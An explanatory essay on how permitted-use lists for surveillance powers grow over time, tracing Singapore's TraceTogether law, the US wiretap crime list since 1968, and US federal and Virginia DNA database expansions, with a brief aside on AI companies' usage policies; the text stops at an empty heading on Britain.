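# How permitted-use lists for surveillance tools, DNA databases and AI models grow, and what has kept some of them stable

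## What a permitted-use list is and the ways it can grow

A permitted-use list is a written list of the purposes for which people may use a technology, the crimes that can justify using it, or the users who may have access to it. Legislatures put such lists into laws on wiretapping and police DNA databases, and companies put them into their terms for genealogy sites, surveillance tools and AI models. Some have grown a great deal since their first version, and a few have hardly changed.

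Singapore wrote a short permitted-use list during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its government introduced TraceTogether, a phone app and token that recorded which users had been close to one another, and promised to use the data only to contain the virus, according to Bloomberg News' *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021). In June 2020 the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, said the data would be used "purely for contact tracing, period". In January 2021 he told parliament that this had been a mistake. According to MustShareNews' *SNDGO Acknowledges Error In Not Stating That Police Can Access Data*, he had not thought of the Criminal Procedure Code, which allowed the police to obtain the data. The police had already done so in a murder case.

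Under a law Parliament passed in February 2021, public agencies may use data that identifies a person only for contact tracing, except that the police may use it to investigate seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping and drug crimes that carry the death penalty (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act*, 2021). The list had grown from the one use the minister promised to eight, but the police had less access than before, because the Criminal Procedure Code had let them obtain the data without any such list. Whether a list has grown therefore depends on whether one compares it with a public promise or with the law already in force.

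### Permissions, bans and the word "only"

The two basic forms of permitted-use list are a permission with listed purposes and a general ban with listed exceptions. An exception, or carve-out, is a use that a rule allows despite a general ban, or a customer whom a company excuses from a general rule. Smart Nation Singapore, the government's digital programme, presented the TraceTogether rule to the public as a ban, saying that the police "may not obtain" the data except for the seven categories.

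A permission and a ban can allow exactly the same uses, but they fail in different ways. A permission does not restrain anyone who has authority from another source, which is how the promise of June 2020 failed. A ban can restrain them if it overrides other laws, as the Singapore bill expressly did. But the protection then depends on a single provision. A legislature that removes the ban allows all the prohibited uses at once, whereas removing a purpose from a permission only takes away a use.

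Wording matters as much as form. Take two invented clauses from a law on a vehicle database:

> A permitted purpose means only the search for a stolen car or a missing person.

> A permitted purpose includes the search for a stolen car or a missing person.

A closed list allows only the uses it names. An open list gives examples, usually after "includes" or "such as", and so allows more than it names. If neither list names finding people with unpaid fines, an officer who wants to do that has no authority under the closed list but can argue that the open list allows it.

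By convention, American drafters treat "means" as exclusive and "includes" as not exclusive, according to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026). The phrase "includes, but is not limited to" is therefore redundant, and the Office advises against it because a reader who sees it in one clause may infer a limit in another clause that lacks it. Courts apply related presumptions, known as canons of construction. One is that naming some things implies leaving out the rest. Another is that a word takes its meaning from its neighbours, which would probably stop a court from stretching the "includes" clause above to people who attended a protest. But text or context can rebut these presumptions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) explains. The word "only" makes a list much harder to stretch, but a legislature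 can still amend the list.

### The channels of growth

A permitted-use list grows most visibly when it gains a new entry. Each entry on the US wiretap list is a predicate offence, a crime whose investigation can justify a wiretap. In 2012 Congress added the construction or use of border tunnels, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Authorization for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*.

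A legislature can also leave the entries unchanged and make the power available at an earlier stage. Federal law on DNA collection began in 2000 with people convicted of a qualifying offence, a crime for which the government may take and store a person's DNA profile. In 2006 Congress added a clause to the U.S. Code that also let the Attorney General collect samples from people under arrest, and that clause lists no offences.

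Permitted uses in Sweden have grown in several other ways, including by letting more agencies direct an existing system. Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes the changes. In 2008 the country's signals-intelligence agency gained the power to collect communications from fibre-optic cables that cross the border. After a public outcry, the government kept the police and the Security Service from directing that collection, though they could still receive relevant reports. In 2013 both gained the right to direct it. Data sharing also adds new users when one agency opens its records to another.

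To balance that change, lawmakers barred the police from receiving intelligence on matters already under criminal investigation. The government later judged the bar impractical because the agency would have had to stop reporting on a planned terrorist attack once suspicions were strong enough to open an investigation. The bar was removed in 2019, which expanded the permitted uses without adding a purpose to any list. Under the weaker rule that replaced it, the police may not use the information in criminal investigations and generally may not pass it to the investigators.

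A permitted-use list can also grow without amendment, when an unchanged word comes to cover more. Swedish lawmakers long treated metadata, the record of who contacted whom, as far less sensitive than the content of a call. That was reasonable for a list of numbers dialled from a landline in the 1960s. A mobile phone's metadata can show where its owner is from minute to minute, yet Naarttijärvi found lawmakers repeating the old privacy analysis almost word for word. New technology widened the term in this case, but an official or a court can also widen one by reading a word such as "security" more broadly than the list's drafters did.

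A list may also refer to another list that somebody else controls. The federal wiretap law lets state prosecutors seek wiretaps for certain named crimes and for other dangerous crimes that a state's own statute designates, so a state legislature can lengthen the list without a vote in Congress. Similarly, licence-plate readers check passing cars against a hot list, a set of plate numbers that another agency often keeps, and whoever adds a plate to it widens what the readers look for.

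When a permitted-use list refers to other law, its wording can determine whether later changes to that law also change the list. Under what American courts call the reference canon, a law that cites a specific provision adopts that provision as it stood when the law passed, while a law that cites a general body of law changes along with it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a Chinese identity system that would let an authority trace an AI agent to the person behind it. Tracing would depend on legal process, and the paper acknowledges as a weakness that if the law allowed more kinds of process, tracing would expand with no change to the technical design.

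The last channel is a private contract that overrides the public text. AI companies publish usage policies, which are rules on what customers may do with their models. A company whose policy forbids tracking individuals could sign a contract that lets one government agency do it. The public policy would stay the same, and outsiders would learn of the exception only if someone disclosed the contract. Companies sometimes also announce red lines, which are uses they say they will refuse to any customer, including a government. In effect, they are promising not to make private exceptions for those uses.

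### Function creep

Critics of surveillance often call this kind of growth function creep, meaning a gradual change in what a system is used for that people would dispute if they noticed it. Hundreds of publications a year use the term, but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself until the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops published *The concept of function creep* (2021). It describes creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a system that processes data.

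In that definition, "transformative" means that the system changes in kind and not only in size. A police database that stores twice as many profiles of convicted burglars is still the same kind of database, but it becomes a different kind when it starts to hold profiles of people whom no court has convicted. "Imperceptibly" means that the change looks like one more small step, so people do not recognise the difference in kind. "Contestable" means that people could reasonably object and that the change therefore needs a debate. "Therewith" adds that the change is open to challenge partly because nobody acknowledged it as a transformation. This lack of acknowledgement is also how Koops separates creep from innovation, which may transform a system just as thoroughly. On this definition, the police request for TraceTogether data in 2020 looks like function creep, since the public believed that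 the data served one purpose. The law of February 2021 does not, whatever one thinks of its contents, because parliament passed it openly.

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes function creep differently, as expansion beyond the original mandate "without an explicit decision". That fits the Swedish history badly, because lawmakers there made an explicit decision at almost every step. They defended each measure by pointing to the one before it, so the total change went unnoticed. In 1989 a committee found it hardly thinkable to extend the loose standards of the terrorism law to serious crime in general. By 2012 police could obtain metadata without any specific level of suspicion if it might be of particular importance in preventing or detecting crimes that could bring two years in prison. Koops's definition covers this case, and it suits permitted-use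 lists better because most of them grow through explicit decisions.

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Arif Kornweitz argues that people build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so talk of "creep" presents normal behaviour as an accident and suggests more control than anyone has. Somebody, usually somebody powerful, also has to decide what a system's proper activity is. Both points seem right about software in general, but they have less force where a written list exists, because the list records what its writers claimed the proper activity was, and anyone can check later uses against it.

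European data protection law includes a rule meant to prevent creep, called purpose limitation, under which data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. The General Data Protection Regulation requires "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" when data is collected. But people can disagree about which purposes are incompatible, and Kornweitz notes that broad police and intelligence mandates can override the rule.

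Drafters can also set blunter limits. Singapore's bill combined closed wording with a duty to delete the data after the pandemic, and the government would have to return to parliament for any new use, the South China Morning Post reported. A sunset clause goes further by ending a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

### Three ways to measure growth

A permitted-use list can grow in the number of its entries, the number of people it covers, or the number of times the power is used. The number of entries is the easiest to count but also the most likely to mislead, because entries differ so much in breadth. In 2004 Congress replaced an itemised list of crimes in the federal DNA law with four short entries, one of which is "any felony", making the list shorter but extending it to more people.

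The number of entries on a list can be a poor measure of how much the list allows, as an invented example shows. A city allows its police to search a database of face photographs when they investigate any of six crimes. In the second year the council adds six more crimes, all rare, such as art theft and piracy. In the third year the list stays the same, but the police add driving-licence photographs to the database. In the fourth year the council simplifies the law by replacing all twelve crimes with a single entry, "any crime punishable by more than a year in prison".

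| Year | Entries on the list | People in the database | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 50,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 12 | 50,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 12 | 400,000 | 200 |
| 4 | 1 | 400,000 | 900 |

In year 2 the number of entries doubles, but the number of searches stays at 200, about as many as detectives have time for. They run 197 of them for the six original crimes, which they see most often, and 3 for the six new ones. In year 3 the numbers of entries and searches stay the same, but each search runs against eight times as many faces. In year 4 the list shrinks to one entry, and use more than quadruples. Anyone who counted only entries would be alarmed by year 2 and reassured by year 4.

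In practice, a list can grow while its use falls. Congress added to the crimes that can justify a wiretap in 2015, 2018 and 2022, while the number of authorised wiretaps fell from 4,148 in 2015 to 1,735 in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Counts of use are also imperfect. Part of the latest fall came from the Drug Enforcement Administration returning to its normal level after it cleared a backlog of cases in 2024. The total also counts court orders regardless of how many messages each one collects, and one federal order in a murder investigation collected 298,626 messages in 90 days.

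The three measures differ widely in Singapore. The list had eight entries, and by February 2021 more than 80 percent of the population had the TraceTogether app or token. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022) reported one police request for the data, for the murder of May 2020, before the law existed. There had been none since, for listed or unlisted offences. The minister gave no reason. The police may have held back, or the seven categories may have produced no case in which the data would have helped. The police still had the authority to use the data and could have done so in the next kidnapping without asking parliament.

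## Adding crimes one by one: the US wiretap law since 1968

Official notes record every change since 1968 to the list of crimes that can justify an American wiretap, and the courts publish a yearly count of wiretaps. Congress created the list in Title III of the *Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968*, and lawyers still call the wiretap law Title III. The act made it a crime, carrying up to five years in prison, to tap a phone or bug a private conversation except as the act allowed. One exception lets investigators listen with a judge's order, but only for evidence of a listed crime. Congress wrote in its findings that wiretapping should be limited to "certain major types of offenses and specific categories of crime". A separate 1978 law covers foreign-intelligence surveillance.

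### How investigators get an order

A federal agent who wants a wiretap needs the approval of a senior Justice Department official before going to a judge. In 1968 only the Attorney General, or an Assistant Attorney General whom the Attorney General had designated, could give that approval. Congress has since added the Deputy and Associate Attorneys General, and the Deputy Assistant Attorneys General in the criminal and national security divisions. In states with their own wiretap laws, of which there were 44 by 2025, the chief prosecutor of the state, or of a county or city, applies to a state judge.

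The U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* requires the judge to find probable cause to believe that someone is committing, has committed or is about to commit a particular crime on the list. The judge must also find probable cause to believe that the tap will pick up communications about that crime and, in most cases, that the suspect uses the phone or place in question. Under the necessity test, normal investigative methods must have failed, or must look unlikely to succeed or too dangerous.

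An order lasts at most 30 days, but a judge who makes the same findings again can extend it by up to 30 days at a time, with no limit on the number of extensions. One order in Queens, New York, ran for 913 days, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2015*. Investigators must minimize listening to conversations the order does not cover. In an emergency, such as an immediate danger of death, they may start at once and apply within 48 hours, but only if they have grounds on which a judge could issue an order.

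The necessity test is less strict than it looks. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and neighbouring states, held in *United States v. Kirk Tang Yuk* (2018) that the test does not make wiretaps a last resort. Agents need only tell the judge how the investigation is going and what difficulties ordinary methods face. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Electronic Surveillance Title III Affidavits*, asks its prosecutors for a detailed discussion of the other methods, so that agents do not resort to wiretaps too readily.

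A judge cannot make exceptions to the list of crimes. Tax evasion is not on it, so no judge can approve a phone tap to investigate tax evasion, even if a lot of money is at stake and no other method would work.

### From seven paragraphs to twenty-one

The 1968 list, in paragraphs (a) to (g), covered espionage, treason, sabotage and riots, crimes under the atomic energy law, murder, kidnapping, robbery, extortion, bribery, interstate betting, theft from freight, counterfeiting, bankruptcy fraud, drug dealing and loan-sharking, along with conspiracy to commit any of them. Much of this was the business of organised crime, which the act's findings gave as the main reason for allowing wiretaps.

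Today the list runs from (a) to (u). It has grown more than the lettering shows, because Congress added many of the new crimes to existing paragraphs. Paragraph (c), which lists sections of the federal criminal code, grew from 13 sections in 1968 to 89 now.

The U.S. Code lists 34 laws that have amended the section since 1968. According to the notes on each amendment, 24 of these laws added at least one crime. Most of the other ten corrected spelling, punctuation or cross-references. The table gives the main additions.

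| Year | Law | Main crimes added |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Organized Crime Control Act | Racketeering, illegal gambling businesses, bombings |
| 1984 | Child Protection Act; Comprehensive Crime Control Act | Sexual exploitation of children; wire fraud, witness tampering, failure to report currency transactions |
| 1986 | Electronic Communications Privacy Act; Anti-Drug Abuse Act | Mail fraud, hostage taking, murder for hire, illegal arms exports; money laundering |
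| 1996 | Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act; Illegal Immigration Reform and Immigrant Responsibility Act | People smuggling, false identity documents, passport and visa fraud |
| 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act | Terrorism, chemical weapons, computer hacking |
| 2003 | PROTECT Act | Child sex trafficking, further child pornography crimes |
| 2006 | USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act | Violence at airports, torture, aggravated identity theft, price-fixing and other antitrust crimes |
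| 2015 | Justice for Victims of Trafficking Act | Forced labour, peonage, involuntary servitude |
| 2018 | Defence authorisation act for 2019; Abolish Human Trafficking Act | Export-control violations; slave-trade crimes |
| 2022 | Bipartisan Safer Communities Act | Gun trafficking, buying guns on behalf of someone else |

Congress usually added a crime to the wiretap list through a small clause in a bill about that crime. Some of these bills responded to recent attacks, as the 2001 act did after 11 September and the 2022 act did a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. Other additions had little to do with the rest of the bill. Congress added antitrust crimes when it renewed a counter-terrorism law, and export-control violations in the annual defence bill.

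Nobody seems to have checked the whole list as it grew. The two laws of 1996, passed five months apart, both added people smuggling, false identity documents and passport fraud, and all three still appear on the list twice. That October Congress voted to add the theft of trade secrets, but the drafters said to insert it after a phrase in paragraph (c) when the phrase was in paragraph (a). The amendment could not take effect, and trade secrets stayed off the list until another law corrected the mistake two years later. In 2018 Congress added crimes such as serving on a slave ship, which prosecutors probably had little need to investigate with wiretaps.

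Parts of the list also grow without being amended, because they cite whole chapters of the criminal code. If Congress adds a crime punishable by more than a year in prison to the chapter on malicious mischief, investigators can argue that the list already covers it. The entry for drug dealing has been open-ended since 1968. It covers dealing in any dangerous drug "punishable under any law of the United States".

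### Whether Congress ever removed a crime

The amendment notes show four deletions that might look like a crime leaving the list.

Two laws of 1984 each added a reference to child exploitation sections to the list, one to sections 2251 and 2252 and the other to "section 2252 or 2253 (sexual exploitation of children)". Congress struck out the latter in 1988. The only section this removed from the list was 2253, which deals with the forfeiture of property and defines no crime.

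In 1990 Congress replaced the list's paragraph on conspiracy. The old paragraph covered conspiracy to commit "any of the foregoing offenses", which left out the firearms crimes that a 1988 law had placed after it. The new paragraph, placed at the end, covers conspiracy to commit any crime on the list, so the change in effect added conspiracy to commit those firearms crimes.

The same 1990 law removed a reference to the destruction of energy facilities. Investigators could still get a wiretap for that crime because it belongs to the chapter on malicious mischief, all of which paragraph (a) had covered since 1986.

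The 2006 deletion removed section 1992 of the criminal code, "relating to wrecking trains". The same act put section 1992 back elsewhere in the same paragraph of the list, now "relating to terrorist attacks against mass transportation", because Congress had broadened the crime.

Every other deletion in the notes removes a stray word, a punctuation mark or an outdated citation. So Congress has not taken any crime off the list in more than half a century. It could still shrink the list indirectly by repealing or narrowing a listed crime, and the notes to the wiretap section might not show that.

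### Ways past the list

Since 1986 the list has not limited the interception of electronic communications, such as texts and emails. Paragraph (3) of the section allows a judge to approve such interception for evidence of any federal felony. Any government attorney can authorise the application, without a senior official's approval. An agent who cannot tap a suspected tax evader's phone calls can therefore ask to read the suspect's emails as they arrive. The judge must still make the other findings, including necessity.

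Whether this loosened the law depends on whether it is compared with the rules for speech or with the earlier treatment of data. The original Title III defined interception as hearing a communication, so it did not protect data. The 1986 act extended the general ban to electronic communications but gave investigators an easier exception than they had for speech. It also gave defendants weaker grounds for excluding evidence. They can ask a court to exclude an unlawfully tapped phone call under Title III itself, but to exclude a text or email they have to show a breach of the Constitution.

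In 2004, telephone taps were 94 percent of those installed, and electronic taps, which then meant pagers, fax machines and computer transmissions, were 2 percent. By 2025, wire surveillance, the category for phone calls, had fallen to 49 percent. Some of that fall may come from how officials fill in the forms, because the telephone share dropped from 92 to 64 percent in 2018 alone. Even so, the exception now covers a far larger part of people's private communication than it did when Congress wrote it. The yearly reports do not show how often prosecutors use it for crimes that are not on the list.

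State investigators can seek wiretap orders for the crimes named in paragraph (2) and for any others their own state adds under its residual phrase. An added crime must carry more than a year in prison and be "dangerous to life, limb, or property". Because the phrase includes property, it can cover theft. The Administrative Office's *Wiretap Report 2014* describes a larceny investigation in Queens in which a 455-day tap picked up 350,230 phone conversations. Larceny is not among the named crimes, so the order presumably rested on the residual phrase. State judges signed about half of all wiretap orders in 2025 (862 of 1,735).

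The state list has also gained named crimes. In 2015 Congress added human trafficking, child sexual exploitation and the production of child pornography, and left a stray double comma in the text. In 2018 it corrected the punctuation by inserting "prostitution" between the two commas, so a reader skimming the amendment could easily have missed that it added a crime.

A lawful tap can also produce evidence of crimes not named in the order. Under section 2517(5), in the law since 1968, officers may use such evidence in their work and share it with other investigators. Prosecutors may present it in court if a judge finds that the interception was otherwise lawful. The other crime does not have to be on the list. If agents tap a drug dealer's phone and hear the dealer discuss hiding income, they can use the conversation in a tax case, although they could not have tapped the phone for that purpose.

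Without such a rule, officers who overheard a confession to an unlisted crime would have to ignore it. But agents might name a listed crime in order to listen for an unlisted one, and the main protection against this is the judge who reviews the evidence afterwards. Congress has also allowed tapped conversations to be used as evidence in more settings. In 1968 witnesses could disclose them only in criminal trials and before grand juries, but now they can do so in any federal or state proceeding.

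### What investigators use the list for

Judges and prosecutors must report each wiretap order to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which sends Congress a yearly summary. The figures below come from those reports and from two of the office's tables, both titled *Authorized Intercepts Granted Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2519*, which cover 2004 to 2014 and 2005 to 2015. "Narcotics" is the share of applications in which a drug crime was the most serious offence under investigation. The wider count adds applications in the "other" offences category, which includes other drug-related crimes.

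| Year | Authorised | Refused | Narcotics | Wider count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1,710 | 0 | 76% | – |
| 2006 | 1,839 | 0 | 80% | – |
| 2008 | 1,891 | 0 | 84% | – |
| 2010 | 3,194 | 1 | 84% | – |
| 2012 | 3,395 | 2 | 87% | – |
| 2014 | 3,554 | 1 | 89% | – |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 0 | 79% | 84% |
| 2016 | 3,168 | 2 | 61% | 82% |
| 2017 | 3,813 | 0 | 53% | 77% |
| 2018 | 2,937 | 2 | 46% | 77% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | – | 49% | 80% |
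| 2025 | 1,735 | – | 51% | 83% |

The totals are rough. Prosecutors may hold back a report during an investigation, so early figures tend to be low. The Administrative Office first counted 2,732 wiretaps for 2011 and later raised its count to 3,944. Some entries are also wrong. According to the office's *Wiretap Report 2024*, the previous year's average cost had included $4.5 billion for one New York county's wiretaps.

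Judges refused 12 of about 42,300 wiretap applications between 2004 and 2018. They could refuse this few and still review applications carefully. A wiretap cost $92,963 on average in 2025, federal applications for phone taps need a senior official's approval, and prosecutors have little reason to bring weak applications. A judge can also ask for more evidence or change the order. But with so few refusals, judges can rarely, if ever, have turned down an application because the crime was not on the list. If the list restrains anyone, it does so earlier, when an investigator sees that a crime is not on it and doesn't apply.

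Most of the recorded fall in drug wiretapping after 2014 looks like a change in labelling. The narcotics category's share of applications fell from 89 percent in 2014 to 46 percent in 2018 and 39 percent in 2019. But the category of other major offences grew from less than 3 percent in 2014 to 31 percent in 2018, and from 2016 the Administrative Office described it as including drug-related crimes. The office's *Wiretap Report 2016* was the first to give a count combining the two categories, with a 2015 figure for comparison, and by that count the share has stayed between 76 and 84 percent.

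The office has not explained the change, and its figures for past years are inconsistent. Its report for 2014 put narcotics at 89 percent that year, while its report for 2024 gave 61 percent for the same year. The wording of the wider count leaves open whether all the "other" cases involved drugs, though the Administrative Office, in a news item, took the 76 percent for 2019 to mean that narcotics was one of the offences under investigation. On the other hand, some drug cases are probably counted under conspiracy, which was the most serious offence in 13 percent of applications that year. Comparing the 76 percent of 2004 with the 51 percent of 2025 does not show that drug cases lost ground, nor does the 83 percent prove that they gained any. Roughly four in five wiretaps have concerned drugs throughout.

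Investigators therefore rely mostly on the narcotics entry, which has been in the law from the start. Federal judges authorised 1,279 wiretaps under the federal list in 2014. Narcotics was the most serious offence in 1,168 of them, according to the Administrative Office's *Major Offenses for Which Court-Authorized Intercepts Were Granted*, which leaves 111 for all the other crimes on the list. Among the other categories, gambling, a staple of organised crime in 1968, changed the most. It accounted for 114 of 1,149 federal and state orders in 1996, according to the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Court-authorized orders for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, but only 13 of 3,554 in 2014, though Congress never changed the gambling entries.

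The yearly number of wiretaps has not tracked the list of permitted crimes either. It more than doubled between 2004 and 2015 and has fallen since. Encryption may explain part of the fall. Investigators could not get past it in four of the wiretaps reported for 2014 and in 486 of the 1,735 reported for 2025.

Even so, these figures may understate how much the added crimes matter. The office counts only the most serious offence in each application, so the table leaves out a money-laundering charge in a drug case. Few cases will ever involve a border tunnel, but wire fraud and mail fraud, added in 1984 and 1986, can cover almost any scheme to cheat people that uses a phone or the post. The 2014 table had no column for terrorism, child exploitation, passport fraud or export controls. Investigators may have used those crimes often as a second ground in drug cases or hardly at all, and Congress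 cannot tell which from the reports it receives.

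## Lowering the threshold: police DNA databases in the United States and Britain

Federal DNA law, like the wiretap law, began with a list of crimes, but its largest expansions came when Congress let officials take samples at an earlier stage. Officials could at first sample people convicted of serious crimes, then anyone convicted of a felony, and now people under arrest and detained non-citizens, including detainees no one suspects of a crime. British police powers expanded in similar stages, and the police also kept the profiles of people who had been acquitted. After a court ruling in 2008, Britain partly reversed course, and the government deleted nearly 1.8 million profiles.

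### How a stored profile produces a match

A stored DNA profile is a short list of numbers. At certain places in human DNA a short sequence repeats, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Everyone inherits one copy of each place from each parent, so a person might have 12 repeats on one copy and 15 on the other. The FBI counted the repeats at 13 places until 2017 and has used 20 since, which gives 40 numbers. Unrelated people almost never share all of them.

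The Combined DNA Index System (CODIS) is the FBI software that links local, state and national databases of DNA profiles. The Congressional Research Service's *DNA Testing in Criminal Justice* (2016) explains that each state's law determines whose profiles the state database may hold, while federal law determines which profiles may enter the national index. The software compares profiles from crime scenes with those of convicted people and arrestees. A match in a case without a suspect is called a cold hit. Detectives normally take a fresh sample from the person to confirm the match. Even a confirmed match does not show how the DNA got to the scene.

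A looser search can find partial matches, which may point to a close relative of someone in the database. Police can find more distant relatives through genealogy sites. A DNA profile contains only a tiny part of a person's genetic information, but the FBI also keeps the physical sample, which contains all of it.

### The federal rules since 1994

One federal law governs whose profiles the national index may hold, and another governs whom federal officials may take samples from. The table lists the main steps. Most profiles in the index come from the states, so the totals show how big the database was at each step but are a poor guide to how much that step added.

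| Step | Who became eligible | Stated reason | Profiles of known people in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA Identification Act, 1994 | People convicted of crimes | Solving murders, sexual violence and other crimes | None until 1998 |
| Backlog Elimination Act, 2000 | Federal offenders convicted of listed crimes, mostly violent or sexual | Clearing untested samples, and adding violent and sexual offenders | About 440,000 |
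| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | People convicted of terrorism-related crimes or any crime of violence | Fighting terrorism | About 750,000 |
| Justice for All Act, 2004 | Anyone convicted of a federal felony | Clearing backlogs, solving crimes, exonerating the innocent | About 2 million |
| DNA Fingerprint Act of 2005 | Anyone under federal arrest, and detained non-citizens | Catching violent criminals whom police could not otherwise identify | About 4 million |
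| Justice Department rule, 2020 | Immigration detainees whom the government had exempted | Routine identification, and solving crimes | About 18 million |

In 1994 Congress let the FBI index the DNA profiles of "persons convicted of crimes", according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 34—Crime Control and Law Enforcement*. That covered any crime, but federal officials had no general power to take samples from prisoners, so the index depended on what the states collected.

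The *DNA Analysis Backlog Elimination Act of 2000* gave federal authorities the power to collect DNA from people convicted of a qualifying offence. The list covered homicide, sexual abuse, child exploitation, slavery, kidnapping, robbery and burglary, along with some crimes committed in Indian country, such as incest and arson. Past convictions counted, so the Bureau of Prisons had to sample a prisoner serving time for fraud who had an earlier conviction for robbery. Refusing to give a sample was a misdemeanour. Congress let the District of Columbia's government choose its own qualifying offences and the Secretary of Defense choose among felonies and sexual offences under military law.

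The Department of Justice's *Regulations Under the DNA Analysis Backlog Elimination Act of 2000* (2003) show how much the short 2001 additions covered. Congress had limited the original manslaughter entry to voluntary manslaughter, and the department now added involuntary manslaughter as a crime of violence. The terrorism entry referred to a list elsewhere in the criminal code, so when Congress added two crimes to that list in 2002 to carry out international conventions, both became grounds for taking DNA. The department also listed two sex crimes that Congress had repealed, because people convicted of them might still be in prison. The department received no comments on its proposal to widen the list.

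In 2004, Congress made every felony a qualifying offence and opened the national DNA index to people facing formal charges and to "other persons whose DNA samples are collected under applicable legal authorities". A state that decided to sample a new group could then send their profiles to the index without a vote in Congress. The act excluded arrestees who had not been charged and samples that people gave voluntarily to rule themselves out of a case.

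Congress removed the exclusion of uncharged arrestees after 14 months, in the DNA Fingerprint Act of 2005, which became law in January 2006 as part of a bill renewing programmes against domestic violence. The act also lets the Attorney General order samples from people who are arrested, without any list of crimes, and from detained "non-United States persons", meaning people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. An arrest for littering in a national park is enough for the government to take a sample, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that four protesters filed against the government.

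The same law made it harder for people to get their profiles removed. Under the 2004 rules, a state had to remove an unconvicted person's profile from the index once all the charges had ended in dismissal or acquittal. Since 2006 it has had to do so only when it receives a certified court order for each charge, so in practice the arrestee has to obtain the paperwork. Someone prosecutors never charge must wait until the deadline for charging has passed, which is five years for many federal crimes. The deletion rule covers only the profile, and the FBI can keep the sample.

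### Immigration detainees

For years the government hardly used its power to take DNA from detained non-citizens. A 2008 regulation told federal agencies to collect the samples but let the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt immigration detainees. Prison Legal News reported that in 2010 Secretary Janet Napolitano got the Attorney General to agree to an exemption, arguing that her department had too few staff to sample between 337,000 and 556,000 detainees a year.

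In March 2020 the Justice Department removed the Secretary of Homeland Security's power to exempt detainees from DNA collection, although Congress had not changed the law. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *CBP to Assess Collection of DNA Samples* attributed the exemption to "operational exigencies and resource limitations". It had never rested on a view that detainees should not be sampled, so it could last only until the government decided to pay for collection.

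The index of detainees' profiles grew from 23,212 in August 2016 to 3,345,692 in December 2025, according to *Raiding the Genome* (2024), a report that Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology has kept updating. About 995,000 of those profiles were added in 2025, after President Trump ordered full collection on his first day back in office. Detainees' profiles made up about 0.2 percent of the wider "offender" index before the 2020 rule and more than 17 percent by the end of 2025. The centre projects that they could exceed a third by 2030 if immigration and criminal agencies both keep adding profiles at their 2025 pace.

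The FBI does not publish which agency sent each profile. The centre subtracted the border agency's known submissions from the total and estimates that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sent nearly 920,000 profiles in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database*. ICE had collected 3,609 samples in all of fiscal 2020.

The department's stated minimum age for routine collection is 14, but border officials sent the FBI the profiles of 492 younger children between January 2025 and January 2026. They included 33 seven-year-olds, 21 five-year-olds and a four-year-old. By mid-2025, according to border records, CODIS held profiles of more than 133,000 children and teenagers. The department has said that the children's samples came from its programme for checking family relationships, but it has not explained why they ended up in a criminal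 database.

The government has also interpreted the word "detained" broadly. It has said that the word can cover people whom officials hold up briefly at an airport during routine processing, according to Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology's *Raiding the U.S. Citizen Genome* (2025). Two members of Congress, Dingell and Raskin (2026), wrote to the government that border officers took DNA from Kevin Larson, a 68-year-old Canadian on his way to a protest in Michigan, after stopping him at a bridge in October 2025. In another case, the government prosecuted Ronald Genao-Díaz for refusing a sample as he was leaving the country. Officers had already verified his fingerprints, passport and national identity card, according to Mohamed's *He Was Leaving the U.S. CBP Demanded His DNA Anyway* (2026). The border agency also added about 2,000 American citizens to the database between 2020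 and 2024, Reason (2025) reported.

Four citizens whom federal agents arrested at protests outside an ICE facility in Broadview, Illinois, sued in May 2026, arguing that taking and keeping their DNA breaches the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. Prosecutors never charged two of them, and the charges against the other two were dismissed. Because the plaintiffs are citizens who were arrested, their case tests the power to take DNA from people under arrest and may settle little about detained non-citizens. The government moved to dismiss the case in October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Briggs v. Mullin* page showed no ruling by mid-November. The Department of Homeland Security has also proposed a rule to collect more biometric data from citizens and non-citizens, which the Institute for Justice opposes in *Public Interest Law Firm Opposes DHS Proposal to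 Collect More Biometric Data* (2026).

### Virginia's two lists

Virginia passed the first state DNA database law in 1989, for people convicted of sexual and certain violent crimes. A year later it extended the law to all felonies, 14 years before Congress did the same for federal crimes. It has since added misdemeanours, including stalking in 2015 and assault and trespass in 2018. Supporters of the 2018 change pointed to Jesse Matthew, who murdered a student, Hannah Graham, in 2014. His DNA matched evidence from a 2005 sexual assault, so a sample taken when he was convicted of trespass in 2010 might have led police to him before he killed her.

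Virginia's separate list for arrests, introduced in 2003, has stayed much shorter. It covers violent felonies such as murder, abduction, robbery, sexual assault and arson. A magistrate or grand jury must first find probable cause, and the state must destroy the sample and the record if the case ends in dismissal or acquittal. The Broadview plaintiffs say no state allows police to take DNA on arrest for trespass or disorderly conduct. So federal agents can take a sample from someone they arrest for trespass in Virginia, while state police would have to wait for a conviction.

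### Britain's expansion and reversal

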